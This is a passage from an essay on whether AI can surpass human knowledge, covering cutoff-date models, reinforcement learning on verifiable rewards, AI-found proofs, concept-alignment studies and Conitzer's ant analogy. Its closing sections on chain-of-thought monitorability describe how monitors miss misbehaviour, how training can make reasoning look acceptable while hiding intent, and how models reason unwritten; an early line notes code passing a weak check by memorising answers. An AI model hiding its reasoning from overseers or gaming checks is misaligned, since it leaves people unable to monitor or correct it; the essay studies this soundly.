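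However, both experiments covered only a small part of what gravity explains. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another, and Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time, so a network needed only ellipses to predict the orbits. Real planets disturb one another's orbits, and the same law also governs tides and falling stones. A network that had to predict all of these would gain more from a single law, but the orbit experiments don't show that it would find one.

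### Models that know nothing after a cutoff date

A more direct test is to train a language model only on old texts and see whether it makes a discovery that came later. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and checking whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, had just argued in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) that it would fail. He distinguishes deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, induction, which finds a general rule in many observations, and abduction, which invents a new explanation. Brahe's records were plentiful enough for induction, but Einstein had hardly any data that required general relativity, so Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have reached his premises by abduction. Zahavy thinks a language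 model could plausibly derive the theory from those premises but could not come up with them.

Scarce data is a problem for the argument from prediction. An AI predicting the entries in Brahe's notebook could check itself against new observations every night, but a revolutionary theory appears for the first time only once, and failing to predict it adds almost nothing to a model's training loss. Still, Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally incapable of abduction goes too far. When a model guesses from a few sentences what kind of person wrote them, it is already inferring a hidden cause from little evidence. Inferring a kind of cause that nobody has described before is much harder.

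Several teams have now built models with a cutoff date. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, summarises a report on them in *Nature*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900 and described to it observations that physicists could already make by then. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea, but it did not develop the thought. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. Most of its answers failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

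This is weak evidence for a ceiling, because the model was small and was trained on little text. *GPT-1905*, a sister model with a 1905 cutoff, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens. The largest K2 model was trained on nearly 400 times as many. A modern model of the same size as *GPT-1905*, trained on as little text, would also be poor at physics, even if that text included Einstein's papers.

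The near miss is also weak evidence against a ceiling. The description of one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, lists a final stage of reinforcement learning for discovery, so imitation alone may not explain the result. According to the same description, the standard version's data included some text from after 1900.

Leaks of this kind are hard to prevent. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model that learned only from texts published before 1931. The model has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens, according to Willison's (2026) blog post about the release, also titled *Introducing talkie*. Yet Zhang Jiaxin reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. Libraries record some dates wrongly, and people introduce errors when they digitise old books.

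*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses two checks for leaks. The first measures a model's surprise at descriptions of 2,344 historical events. For the models with a cutoff, surprise began to rise shortly before the cutoff date and was higher afterwards, as expected if their training data didn't cover the later events. The second check asks the model about each event and treats correct answers about later events as signs of a leak. This works only if the model can recall events from before its cutoff, since a model that couldn't recall any history would also pass.

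Newer models have done better than Zahavy's argument might suggest. Zhang Jiaxin reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked with Vafa on the orbit experiments, called this a genuine conceptual advance because the AI had introduced small new abstractions. But developers now commonly train their best models on rewards as well as on human text, so such successes can't show how far imitation alone would go.

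Even a model that could produce a new idea would have to recognise it as a good one. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reasons that a discovery is by definition missing from the training data, so to make one, a model must give some probability to statements that nobody wrote, most of which are false. The paper builds on a statistical method for estimating how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how much lies outside it. The paper places discoveries on a fairly narrow frontier of conjectures, but shows that even there they are mixed with falsehoods.

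Hla's model produced its remark about pulses of light among many worthless answers. We notice it because we know what Einstein went on to propose, which a reader in 1900 could not have known. Most physicists resisted the idea even when it came from Einstein, and accepted it only after Arthur Compton's X-ray experiments in 1923.

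## What training beyond human examples has achieved

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often tell a good answer from a bad one quickly, which nobody in 1900 could do for remarks about pulses of light. People can write a proof in Lean, a language precise enough for a program to check every step, and the program will accept a valid proof even if its main idea has never occurred to a mathematician. Developers can therefore train a model on the results of its own attempts, without needing anyone who already knows the answer.

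### Turning a check into training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each of a model's attempts at a task, giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then compares each score with the average for the group of attempts. In simplified form, it moves the parameters in the direction

Σ (r_i − r̄) · ∇ ln p(attempt_i)

where r_i is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average score, and ∇ ln p(attempt_i) is the change that would make attempt i more likely. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt then has a weight of 0.75 and each failed one a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

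This formula contains no human answer to match, unlike the pretraining loss. A correct proof earns a reward of 1 whether it comes from a textbook or has no precedent, so in principle human ability does not limit the model's. Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding it. For example, one multiplication can confirm the factors of 8,633.

A careless check rewards wrong solutions. If a program tests a sorting routine on only three lists, code that has memorised the three answers will pass.

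### Go with and without human games

DeepMind used the board game Go to test how much a system could learn from its own attempts. Its program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players. It then improved by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its reward. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about one time in 10,000.

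AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games alone. That network predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero but played much worse. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later came to play previously unknown variations more often.

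Human examples were therefore only a head start in Go. Training a language model without them would be much harder. Every game of Go has a winner, even if both players move at random, so an untrained program can learn from its first games. A random string of symbols is practically never a proof, and a model that started from random text would score zero on every task, which would leave it no successes to learn from.

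David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want to apply the lesson much more widely. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI will come to learn mainly from the consequences of its own actions. One example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. They object to human ratings because raters can reward only what they already appreciate. Feedback from someone who has eaten a cake is more informative than feedback from someone who has only read the recipe. They also doubt that AI should reason as people do, since a model trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits.

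### New ability or better aim

Many researchers suspected that training on verifiable rewards did less than this for language models, and only made them produce more reliably what they could already produce now and then. To test this, they give a model many tries at each problem. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

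A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. So a model that seems unable to solve a problem when given one try may, in some sense, already have the ability.

Yue and colleagues used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) to compare models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models solved more of the problems when given enough tries. The original models already produced the trained models' kinds of reasoning when sampled. Six training algorithms performed about equally well, and all left much of the original model's potential unused. Training a model on the output of a stronger one did add new patterns of reasoning.

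Training can raise a model's score when it gets one try per problem but lower it when it gets many. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems, and training raises this to 60% on seven of them and lowers it to zero on the other three. With one try per problem, the average score rises from 2% to 42%. With 100 tries per problem, the original model solves 87% of the problems on average and the trained model only 70%, because it no longer produces the solutions that occasionally worked on the other three.

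One reply is that a model given many tries can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers on AIME, an American school competition often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one at least once in 256 tries about 23% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME even with many tries. This reply is weaker for programming, where code that passes a good set of tests is rarely a lucky guess.

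Other researchers think most of the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many tries it had. But the original model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's output, so the experiment didn't start with a model trained on human text alone.

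*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which has the model build up to harder problems, can take a model beyond its starting point. The formula for k tries shows why this might work. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 tries, a group of eight attempts has only a 0.08% chance of containing a success, so almost every round of training is wasted. If practising easier tasks raises the model's success rate on that task to 2%, the chance rises to 15%.

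The two sides partly disagree about what "already able" means. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about 8 in 10^31, so a billion tries a second since the Big Bang would probably not have been enough. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, the model completes the proof 37% of the time. It has learned no new steps, but it can now complete a proof that it would in practice never have completed before. Yue and colleagues' finding is good evidence about the short training runs they studied. It doesn't imply that such training can achieve little overall, because strengthening what a model sometimes does can greatly extend what it can do in practice.

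### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

By late 2026, the evidence included more than school competitions. In May, an AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), and people improved on the result within weeks. Larger results came in the autumn.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles with many rules, where each rule links two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because you can pick a value for one unknown and follow the rules from there. Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard when a few rules have to fail, so that even distinguishing a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can is as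 hard as solving a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife's first impressions of an AI's proof. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, is a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Proofs in this field often use a code, which turns a single value into a long string so that a test can detect inconsistent answers after reading only a few symbols. People had invented several, such as the long code and the short code. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and she called it alien. She still thought a different code, which she considers natural, might lead to a proof.

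The new code is the best example so far of a model inventing a central idea. But the conjecture and the strategy of pairing a code with a test came from people, and Moshkovitz noted that the paper relied heavily on earlier work. People were also close to the result. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. Three days later he and two doctoral students posted 95 pages proving a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), their proof also depends on a new construction of an error-correcting code. So people had also thought of looking for a new code, though the particular one the model found may be alien.

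### Old tools for VP ≠ VNP

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP depend more visibly on human tools. Leslie Valiant made the conjecture in the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20 × 20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only a few thousand operations. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication.

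On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that the permanent of an n × n grid needs at least

2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

operations, where Ω allows for a constant factor in the exponent. Since n^c equals 2^(c · log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, this is more than any fixed power of n. OpenAI released its own proof, with a slightly weaker bound, later the same day.

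*VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes how Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to divide the problem into two cases. An argument about matrix rank handles one case, and the other needs diagonalization, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book" and thinks, from a first look, that the two companies' proofs use similar techniques.

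The proofs took a different approach from the one people had developed. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni's research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, set out to separate the permanent from the determinant with advanced geometry and algebra. Anthropic's proof uses almost none of that geometry. Its parts were already known, but nobody had combined them in this way, although specialists had known about the problem for nearly 50 years.

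AI has also produced results that contradict expert opinion, which a model that only repeated that opinion could not have done. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are. The refutation lowered Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP, the field's most famous conjecture, from 97% to 95%, and the VP ≠ VNP result raised it to 96%. One of OpenAI's October papers solved a quantum computing problem that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected.

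### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, gives a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. This limit depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where Bernhard Riemann said they all do. An unreleased version of Claude raised this to 67.2%, "drawing on extensive prior research by mathematicians", according to Anthropic. In October another AI proof established the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros within a narrower region. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through that proof.

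On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the discovery. He says that he started the search in an easier area of mathematics and then steered it towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that a crucial late step came from Claude.

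A person therefore contributed more to finding this proof than to finding many of the others, yet it is the hardest for people to read. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary language and gave up after more than 250,000 pages. Because the proof is so hard to read, it is difficult to judge how much of it consists of familiar ideas.

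AI discoveries aren't always long and obscure. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but understood the argument well enough to simplify it themselves.

These results show that systems that start from human text can go beyond what any human has proved, but they don't settle the dispute about k tries. The October proofs came from an unreleased OpenAI model (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*), so outsiders can't sample its pretrained version to see how often it would have succeeded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

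### Research without an answer key

A proof checker tests whether an argument is valid, but not whether anyone can follow it. According to Aaronson, Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI, and that its citations were often irrelevant. In *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics credits another of OpenAI's October papers with new ideas but finds it needlessly hard to read. He suspects much of the release is similar.

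A model that could prove the Unique Games Conjecture wrote up the proof surprisingly badly. One possible explanation is that Lean rejects bad proofs, so a model can try again and learn from the failure, but no program can detect when a reader is lost. The same may hold for research in other fields, where a report can miss the point without failing any automatic test. If this is right, models used to be limited by what they could copy and are now limited by what somebody can check.

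The October release as a whole offers some support. It contained 722 papers, and three days later Quanta Magazine reported that about 42% had Lean versions. OpenAI had already withdrawn three papers in algebraic geometry because of a misplaced minus sign, an error of the kind a proof checker catches. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers in his field too vague to count as proofs. The comparison is imperfect because some fields are harder to put into Lean, and those fields may also be harder for the model.

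A program can confirm that a proof written in Lean is valid, but people still have to check what was proved. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, points out that somebody has to read the Lean statement to make sure it is the theorem in question.

Besides a good way to check its answers, a model needs some chance of success, or intermediate problems that it can solve first. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said after the company announced ten major results in August that it had tried other major problems without success. Lean could check a proof that P ≠ NP as readily as it checked the proof that VP ≠ VNP, but Fortnow thinks that finding one remains far out of reach for people and machines.

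Things that a computer can't check today may become checkable. We can test whether an engine runs, and a drug trial eventually gives a result. Silver and Sutton want AI to learn from outcomes like these. Getting them takes longer and costs more than running Lean, so we should expect models to go beyond human ability later in such fields than in mathematics. The hardest cases are those where people disagree about what a good result would be, such as which research question is worth five years of work.

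### What becomes of Byrnes's either-or

Byrnes expected language models to keep depending on imitation and so stay close to human knowledge. His expectation now looks wrong in mathematics. The ceiling on imitation no longer gives much reason to reject premise 3 of the chimpanzee comparison, because developers don't rely on imitation alone.

Byrnes could answer that the new proofs are still close to human knowledge. People posed all the problems, VP ≠ VNP was proved by combining old tools, and Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof. But human mathematicians also build almost everything from earlier work. If finding a proof that specialists had failed to find for 167 years doesn't count as going far beyond what people know, few human discoveries would count either. The code in the Unique Games proof is also hard to describe as imitation of anyone.

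The other half of Byrnes's either-or, that going beyond human examples requires consequentialist search and makes models ruthless by default, holds only in a weaker form. A model looking for a proof is searching for a way to reach an outcome. But these models combined search with imitation. They used Strassen's and Valiant's ideas, which they had learned from text, and found out by trying what else would work. Byrnes's argument requires search to displace what models learned from people, and so far the two have operated together. A list of theorems can't show whether this kind of training also changes a model's motives.

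His sealed box is a harder test than any of these proofs. Models inside it would have to work for the equivalent of thousands of years without a mathematician to propose a conjecture or decide that a result was worth pursuing. Lean could keep errors out of their proofs, which addresses part of Byrnes's worry about accumulating mistakes. But the models could still produce millions of correct but unimportant theorems, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof, even of a trivial theorem.

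## Whether AI uses human concepts and reasons readably

Moshkovitz called the code in the Unique Games proof alien, but she recognised it as a code and knew what its noise test was for. So a model can outdo people while using ideas they already have or could learn. If most of an AI's ideas are like that, premise 4 of the chimpanzee comparison is doubtful, since it assumes people could not follow a superintelligence's methods or work out its aims. People would have an even better chance of following an AI that wrote its reasoning down.

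### How researchers compare concepts

A language model stores what it has learned as numbers, so nobody can look up a concept inside it. When the model processes a word, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer.

Researchers can compare a model's concepts with human ones by asking it how similar various things are, as psychologists ask people. They can also train a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in the model's activations that separates, say, sentences about animals from sentences about tools. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain that distinction, although the model may not use it. A third method compares the model with brain scans. Because a brain and a network have no corresponding parts, researchers make one table of how similar each pair of objects is according to the model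 and another of how similar the brain's responses to them are, then check how closely the two tables match.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used both similarity judgements and brain scans. They showed 1,854 objects three at a time and asked which was the odd one out, using 4.7 million of the 1.06 billion possible trios. The human answers came from 12,340 people. ChatGPT-3.5 answered from short descriptions and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 from pictures.

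Du and colleagues then looked for a small set of weights for each object that would reproduce the answers. If s_ij is the similarity between objects i and j, found by multiplying their weights together and adding up the results, the probability that k is the odd one out is

e^(s_ij) / ( e^(s_ij) + e^(s_ik) + e^(s_jk) )

Suppose an almond and a carrot have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 0.5 with a satellite. The formula then gives the satellite an 86% chance of being the odd one out.

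Capturing people's answers took about 66 weights per object, each standing for a property such as being an animal or being food. Du and colleagues also extracted 66 properties from each model. Forty-two of Gemini's and 31 of ChatGPT's matched a human property, though a match required a correlation of only 0.4, at which one property accounts for 16% of the variation in the other. People sometimes grouped things because they were red, white or black, but neither model had a property for any of these colours, even though Gemini saw the pictures. The models divided some things more finely than people did, for example by separating vegetables from other food.

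People looked at photographs of natural scenes during the brain scans. Gemini's table of similarities matched the brain's about 85% as well as the table from human judgements did, and ChatGPT's matched it about 60% as well. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also reports that models that learned only by predicting text closely match both human judgements and brain activity.

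Human-like answers could still come from a system that works quite differently inside, as in Yudkowsky's actress analogy. Du and colleagues provide a little evidence on this. For the text model Llama 3.1, the answers and the activations resembled human judgements about equally, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.49. For Qwen2-VL, which accepts images, the answers resembled human judgements much more than the activations did (0.70 against 0.42). But those activations came only from the part of the model that processes images, so the gap may be weak evidence about the model as a whole.

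### Where the likeness runs out

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models matched people well on features that don't depend on the senses or movement, and poorly on those that do. An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 was closer to people than GPT-3.5 and linked the improvement to GPT-4's training on images.

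This pattern is fairly encouraging for the inheritance view, because the concepts developers most need a model to share, such as honesty and consent, are not mainly about how things look or feel. But rating the word "honest" is much easier than deciding whether a misleading silence counts as a lie, and these studies did not test that kind of judgment.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. They used a program to group the items by the activations of more than 40 models, then measured how well the groups matched the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.55 in the best layer.

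That is well above chance, but Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well. These are simple programs from 2013 and 2014 that learn by tracking which words occur near each other. A model can evidently acquire the rough outlines of human categories without understanding much.

The models agreed less with people within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the models' numbers for "robin" were closer to those for "bird" than the numbers for "penguin" were. For most models that predict the next token, the correlation between this closeness and human ratings was below 0.15. The models might still know which birds are typical but store that knowledge in some form other than closeness between two words.

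Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently people and models sort things. They scored each set of categories by

L = complexity + distortion

Complexity is how much a category tells you about which item you have. If eight items are in two groups of four, learning the group narrows eight possibilities to four, which is 1 bit. If each item has its own group, complexity is 3 bits. Distortion is how spread out the items in a group are, measured with the model's numbers. A low L means a few tight groups. The models' groups always had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress meaning more than people do and lose nuance.

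I would be wrong to read much into a contest on these terms.

The sorting program forms its groups to reduce distortion, while people never tried to make their categories compact in a model's numbers. Human categories were therefore likely to score worse than the program's groups, regardless of what the models had learned. The models' weak match with people on which birds are typical is better evidence of a real difference. Shani and colleagues needed access to the activations, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. The two main models in Du and colleagues' study are old.

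They examined 57 saved stages in the training of the model OLMo-7B and found that it reached 80% of its final agreement with human categories in the first 10% of training. That fits Carlsmith's argument that a model has human concepts before anyone tries to shape its motives.

All these studies are better suited to finding human concepts than foreign ones. Du and colleagues extracted 66 properties from each model because people had 66, and human experts then named them. The names aren't entirely imagined, since nobody could make sense of properties extracted from random numbers. But testing a model on categories such as birds and furniture shows only how well it handles those categories, so finding concepts that people lack requires a different method.

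### Chess concepts that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Researchers found familiar chess concepts in its network, so some shared concepts come from facing the same problem and would not disappear if developers used less human data. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, then looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. They complain that most researchers try to "shoehorn" machine knowledge into human knowledge.

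AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and comparing them. Schut and colleagues assumed that it prefers one continuation to another because of some concept, and that the concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. They searched for the simplest v that satisfied

v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t

where z⁺_t stands for the activations along the continuation AlphaZero preferred and z⁻_t for those along one it rejected. "Simplest" here means having as few large entries as possible. No human label appears anywhere in this search.

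The method produced many candidate concepts, some of which were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To remove these, Schut and colleagues used an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. They kept a concept only if the student rarely found the right moves at first but improved on new positions after seeing examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because human games explained those concepts as well as AlphaZero's games did, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

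Finally, four leading grandmasters tried positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one example, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn early which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero never formed those habits.

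Four players is a small sample, and they may partly have been getting used to AlphaZero's style. Still, the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that whatever a machine learns without people must be beyond human understanding. Chimpanzees have learned nothing comparable from humans. They can follow a pointing finger but have never learned a surveyor's reasons for choosing a route.

The study by Schut and colleagues doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because it kept only concepts that a student could pick up from examples and so could not have found an unteachable one. Chess also makes teaching unusually easy, because teacher and student both know the pieces, the rules and the aim. Even so, it took a research team to extract the concepts and some of the world's best players to learn them. People overseeing an AI that runs a company might face thousands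 of unfamiliar ideas, with far less time to study each.

### If ants could instruct humans

Learning a foreign concept after the fact also differs from giving instructions in advance. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer assumes that a superintelligence would obey people and asks what they could sensibly tell it to do. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them and writes short memoirs from those humans' point of view.

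In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. When a disease kills whole colonies, the humans do nothing, because the ants could only ask for things they understood. In another memoir, humans have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ants. The ants would have hated this, but they couldn't have forbidden it because they had no idea an anteater farm was possible.

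Each of the obvious safeguards has a drawback for the ants. If humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop a drug against the fungus. If they may only give information, they can point out food but can't explain infection. If they must leave the ant hill exactly as it is but may do anything else to protect it, they fill the galaxy with laboratories for the sake of ants that can never live anywhere but Earth. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything, and decides to send some of them off at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what ants would want from physics they can't comprehend.

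Human data would help with some of this. Humans who had learned from a vast record of what ants thought would know that the ants did not have anteater farms in mind, and might avoid them if they cared. But the record would not show what ants thought about options they had never considered. Similarly, before ventilators existed, hardly anyone needed to decide whether someone was dead if their brain had stopped working but their heart still beat. Even perfect knowledge of how people had used the word "dead" until then would not have settled the question.

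People did more or less settle it by learning how ventilators worked and arguing about it, which ants could never do. Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that people could always learn enough, with help from AI, to have a useful say. But he sees no reason for confidence, and points out that quantum physics is still unintuitive after a century. This example is weak, because engineers use quantum physics to design microchips without finding it intuitive. People may be able to make good decisions about things they only partly understand if somebody honestly explains the consequences.

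Conitzer also says that many alignment researchers probably have a more modest AI in mind, and that their methods may suit it. He is warning about an AI as far above people as people are above ants. His warning applies less the closer AI stays to the situation of AlphaZero and the grandmasters.

### Why models think aloud in human language

Shared concepts are of limited use to an overseer who can't tell what a model is reasoning about, but today's models do much of their reasoning in writing.

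A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it produces. To solve a problem that needs more, it can write down intermediate results and read them back. For instance, to multiply 47 by 36, it might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 1,692. It learned to do this from textbooks and forum answers in which people write out their working.

Reinforcement learning makes a model's written reasoning far more powerful. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls mid-2023 results that convinced him the company could scale up this training, which lets pretrained models form their own chains of thought. These chains begin in human language because that is what the pretrained model writes, but rewarding the final answer gives the model no reason to keep them readable.

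A chimpanzee watching a human has nothing comparable to a model's chain of thought to read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call chains of thought a unique opportunity for safety because overseers can check them for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They add that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Experiments in 2025 supported this assessment. Chains of thought often revealed what a model was doing, but they left out some of what influenced its answers. Training a model to make its reasoning look acceptable could also make the text less informative without improving the model's behaviour.

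People may also be unable to follow a chain of thought even when they can read each step. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, could make every step explicit and still be too long for anyone to read in full.

### Signs that the text reveals less

Models' reasoning could become less readable if they learned to do more of their thinking before writing anything, if developers adopted designs that carry more of the reasoning in numbers instead of text, or if training gave models more control over how their reasoning reads.

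OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines such changes through two indirect measures. One is how well a model reasons without writing a chain of thought. The other is how far it can control what its chain of thought looks like. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase that control. Some changes in design improve unwritten reasoning, and so does lower perplexity, which is a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text:

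perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model with an average loss of 0.61, like the one that had learned how often people name Canberra as the capital, has a perplexity of 1.84. This means its predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among 1.84 equally likely tokens.

The perplexity finding suggests that better prediction of text makes models less dependent on thinking in text. This is awkward both for people who expect AI's likeness to humans to fade, who usually blame reinforcement learning, and for people who trust in human data, who expect more of it to keep models readable. OpenAI concludes that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent, but acknowledges that both measures are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and may need to if the plan is long enough.

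The newest models fit the forecast. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

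Overseers have evidence besides the chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. But the primer warns that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops. Actions can also reveal a plan too late to stop it, so researchers want to know what a model is thinking even when it writes nothing.

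### Translating what a model does not write

Anthropic says its models "talk in words but think in numbers", and reports finding an internal workspace in Claude that holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) try to translate these numbers into words.

The method starts with two copies of the model. The first describes a set of activations in text, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activations close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

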